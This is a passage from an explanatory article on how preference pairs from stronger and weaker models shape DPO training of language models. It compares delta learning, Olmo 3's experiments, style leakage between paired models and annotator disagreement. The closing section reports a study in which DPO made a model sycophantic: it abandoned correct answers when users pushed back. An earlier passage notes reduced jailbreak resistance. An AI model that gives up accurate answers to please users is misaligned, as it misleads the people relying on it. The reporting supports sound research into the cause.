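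The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the original. Data from the same pair of Qwen models also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, with an average score of 55.0 compared with 54.8.

Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" is slightly misleading. Its average was about the same as the SFT model's, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the SFT model's score, so some of the maths gain may be ordinary learning from a better model. The Llama pairs are a cleaner test because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the SFT model's 76.0, yet DPO on its answers raised the SFT model to 81.5.

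Both capability and alignment improve. With the best Qwen pairs, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA account for just over half of the rise in the average score, and maths accounts for most of the rest. Scores on two tests of general reasoning and reading rose by less than a point each.

Safety fell, mainly because the model became easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving unsafe answers. Its average score for resisting jailbreaks dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on this measure and the 1.5B version scores 71.1, so the preferred responses came from the worse model on this trait. But the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which both sets of pairs share, were partly responsible.

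### How much contrast is enough?

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and always preferred the larger model's answer. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The gains grew until the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gap in Tülu 3's original pairs was larger than that, which helps explain why the cheap pairs could match them.

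The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but improving it further added little once the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained.

Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from a model of 32 or 14 billion. During training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, as in the displacement experiments described earlier. Both kinds of answer were much better than what the trained model usually wrote, so DPO may have been pushing it away from good answers.

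### Why can contrast teach when imitation has stopped working?

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain this. Suppose that the chosen answers come from one distribution and the rejected answers independently from another. The DPO loss is then lowest when

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x) )^(1/β)

SFT on the chosen answers would instead make the model match π_chosen.

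An SFT model might check its working in 60% of its answers, while the model that writes the chosen answers does so in 50% and the one that writes the rejected answers in 20%. Imitating the chosen answers would lower the SFT model's rate to 50%. DPO instead depends on the contrast within the pairs, and the odds of checking are four times as high in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones (1 against 0.25). With a β of 1, DPO would ideally multiply the SFT model's odds by four, from 1.5 to 6, raising its rate to 86%. A smaller β would raise it further.

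Anything that the two writers do equally often has a ratio of one and doesn't affect the result. DPO can therefore avoid learning a shared weakness that SFT would copy. In practice, training stops well before the ideal result and answers differ in many ways at once, but the example shows how a model can become better than both writers.

### Olmo 3's comparison of imitation and contrast

Olmo 3's developers tested this on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. They first tried more SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, then used DPO to train the model to prefer those same answers to ones from Qwen3-0.6B.

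| Test | SFT checkpoint | More SFT | DPO | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 88.8 | 55.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 41.5 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 78.2 | 29.8 |
| Exam questions (AGI Eval) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 90.2 | 59.2 |
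| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 11.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 14.8 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 62.3 |
| **Average** | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 83.2 | 35.1 |

More SFT lowered every score, even though Qwen3-32B was better than the SFT checkpoint on every test. The developers argue that the model had already learned from better examples, so it had little to gain from imitating these. That is plausible, since they had filtered the original SFT data heavily. But more training on a narrower set of answers can also overwrite earlier learning, whatever the quality of those answers. Mixing in some of the original data might have reduced the damage.

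DPO on the same answers improved the model, except in instruction following. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-0.6B on IFEval, yet DPO lowered the trained model's score by 4.5 points. A large gap in some skill between the two models that generate the answers does not guarantee that the trained model will learn that skill.

The developers also ran reinforcement learning from the final SFT and DPO checkpoints. The averages given earlier favoured the model that had been through DPO, but its advantage was uneven:

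| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RL | SFT, DPO, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Exam questions (AGI Eval) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
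| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

On logic puzzles and instruction following, reinforcement learning brought both models to about the same level. The largest difference was on GPQA, where the model with DPO scored 7.5 points higher. GPQA is one of the noisiest tests in the set, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

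DPO may have helped because it gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward. When the developers let each model try an AIME problem up to 32 times, the DPO model was more likely to solve it at least once.

Nearly all the tests in these two tables measure capability. On the alignment measures covered earlier, the same pairs improved chat but added less than 2 points to safety.

Contrast also mattered for pairs labelled by a judge. When the developers tried a better judge and a newer pool of models to write the answers for the Instruct models, the results were no better than with OLMo 2's older data, and sometimes worse. They suspected that most of the new answers were too good to provide a useful contrast. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer turned out to be essential.

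Good pairs can still fail to improve a model if the training setup is wrong. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's Think pairs for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it was after SFT. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks. They had set up these mechanisms for the higher learning rates of earlier stages.

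### Is the chosen answer more important than the contrast?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They started from the same Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint as Geng and colleagues and used a reward model to rate several answers to each prompt, which let them vary the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

| What they changed | What they held steady | Effect on AlpacaEval 2 |
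|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | Size of the gap, approximately | +7.1 to +8.7 points |
| Worse rejected answers, so a wider gap | Chosen answers | +0.8 to +1.4 points |

These measurements don't really conflict with the delta learning results. Both studies found that widening an already adequate gap adds little, and the smaller gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may already have been adequate. The two teams rated answers on different scales, so we can't check this directly.

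They also emphasised different tests. Improving the chosen answers added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1 to 3 on MMLU and GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, so an 8-point gain on one test would raise their average by about 0.7 points, which would be easy to miss.

The conclusions do conflict on whether the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. Pan and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than the answers it learns to prefer. However, the Tülu model reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after learning to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to weaker ones, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 17.8. Pan and colleagues reached a similar score, 36.5, with their best chosen answers and about a sixth as many pairs. Their formula doesn't imply a limit either. The ideal model matches the chosen answers when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the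 reference model, but it can outperform them when β is smaller or the rejected answers are weaker.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how much each model could still learn by imitation. When Pan and colleagues ran SFT on their best UltraFeedback answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 35.8, almost as much as with DPO. DPO still scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.2 versus 57.1). The Tülu checkpoint evidently still had a lot to learn from good chat examples, whereas Olmo 3's Think checkpoint got worse when it imitated a stronger model.

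The source of the rejected answers can matter more than how bad they are. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with rejected answers written by the model itself, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. The gain was much smaller when the chosen answers in the rest of the data were poor.

In practice, it is hard to improve the chosen answers without also increasing the contrast. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected answers from the gap in quality within each pair. Using a stronger model for the chosen answers widened the quality gap on all five aspects of reasoning that the paper measured. According to its analysis, this wider gap explains why the trained models also improved on unfamiliar kinds of task.

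### What if style gives away the label?

A pair of models can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how this can mislead DPO when the same two models write all the answers. If the chosen model uses some feature, such as bold text, with probability p₁ and the rejected model with probability p₂, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with an accuracy of

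½ + ½ · | p₁ − p₂ |

Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bold text in 90% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses it in 30%. Picking the answer with bold text, and guessing at random when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to use bold text, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't help. With many models in the pool, the model that uses more bold text writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so bold text becomes a less reliable clue.

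Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, and made several versions of it, each with all the answers rewritten by a single pair of models. On average over four tests, the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1. Six other student models also gained less from single-pair data than from the original.

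For two of the pairs, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the chosen maths answers from the rejected ones by formatting alone. Given one of each, it would identify the chosen answer 83% of the time for one pair and essentially always for the other. This suggests that style caused the poor results, but the researchers didn't test that by removing the formatting differences and retraining.

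The success of a single pair may depend a great deal on which two models it combines. Single pairs worked very well for Geng and colleagues, who also compared them with OLMo 2's preference data. The size of the student is unlikely to be the reason, because Curci and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which Geng and colleagues used, as a single pair. In that pair, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer 82% of the time when paired with Qwen3-0.6B.

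Using more models helped even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted a pool of models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and treated answers from higher tiers as the preferred ones. With nine models writing the answers, three of four student models improved more than with single pairs of models. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the original judged data still worked clearly better.

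### How much does disagreement between annotators matter?

Human labels are often inconsistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. How much this limits training depends on why people disagree.

If all pairs were equally difficult and annotators sometimes made random mistakes, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that about one label in six went against the majority. More labels would average these mistakes out. Alternatively, annotators might all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, perhaps because half of them like short answers and half like long ones. This also gives 73% agreement, but a model could not learn which answer to favour from the split pairs, however many labels a developer collected. Real datasets probably lie between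 these two cases.

Random labelling mistakes may do little harm. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, it agreed with the rule of preferring the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. Changing the other fifth of the labels lowered the average score only from 63.4 to 62.9, although the TruthfulQA score rose from 57.7 to 62.4.

They also proved a related result for a simple classifier. A student that is right 80% of the time can improve by learning from two weaker teachers, one right 70% of the time and the other 60%. The difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier. In a model with more than about 2,000 parameters, the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's, so at least 90% of such pairs would improve the student.

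Labels based on model size are less reliable for reasoning than for tasks in which models search for information. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the labels against known correct answers, in the roughly one pair in five where exactly one answer was right. The labels favoured the right answer 85–89% of the time for search tasks, but only about 66% of the time for reasoning. Training on pairs from one family of search models made a stronger student model slightly worse.

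### A strong contrast can make a model sycophantic

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that it more than doubled during Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's DPO stage. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. They pushed back after each correct answer, for example with "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and was 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

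About half of the pairs used in that stage preferred Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B, and GPT-4.1 had judged most of the others. The researchers trained on each kind separately:

| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, the same Qwen pairs reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset | 21.3% |

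Qwen3-32B gave in only 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The student became far more sycophantic than either teacher. Similarly, the model in the headings experiment used far more headings than any of its examples.

DPO on Tülu 3 8B's original judged pairs lowered the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. The prompts and the use of DPO therefore can't fully explain the increase.

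It is less clear what the student learned from the pairs. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate fairly well, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation. OLMo 2 is a useful check because its 7-billion-parameter model is more sycophantic than its 32-billion one. Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and preferring the 14B model's answers still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, so some other difference between large and small models probably contributes.

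The test also captures only some kinds of pressure. When the user named a particular wrong option, the SFT model already switched 97.5% of the time, and DPO made almost no difference. DPO mainly made the model give in to pushback that it had previously resisted.

A developer would have struggled to spot this problem by reading the data. Only 4% of the pairs contained more than one exchange with the user. Just 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model abandoning a right answer. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an automatic method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar sycophancy rates to write the two answers, which could mean having a judge select from a large pool. Developers would then need to test the models that write the answers as well as the answers.
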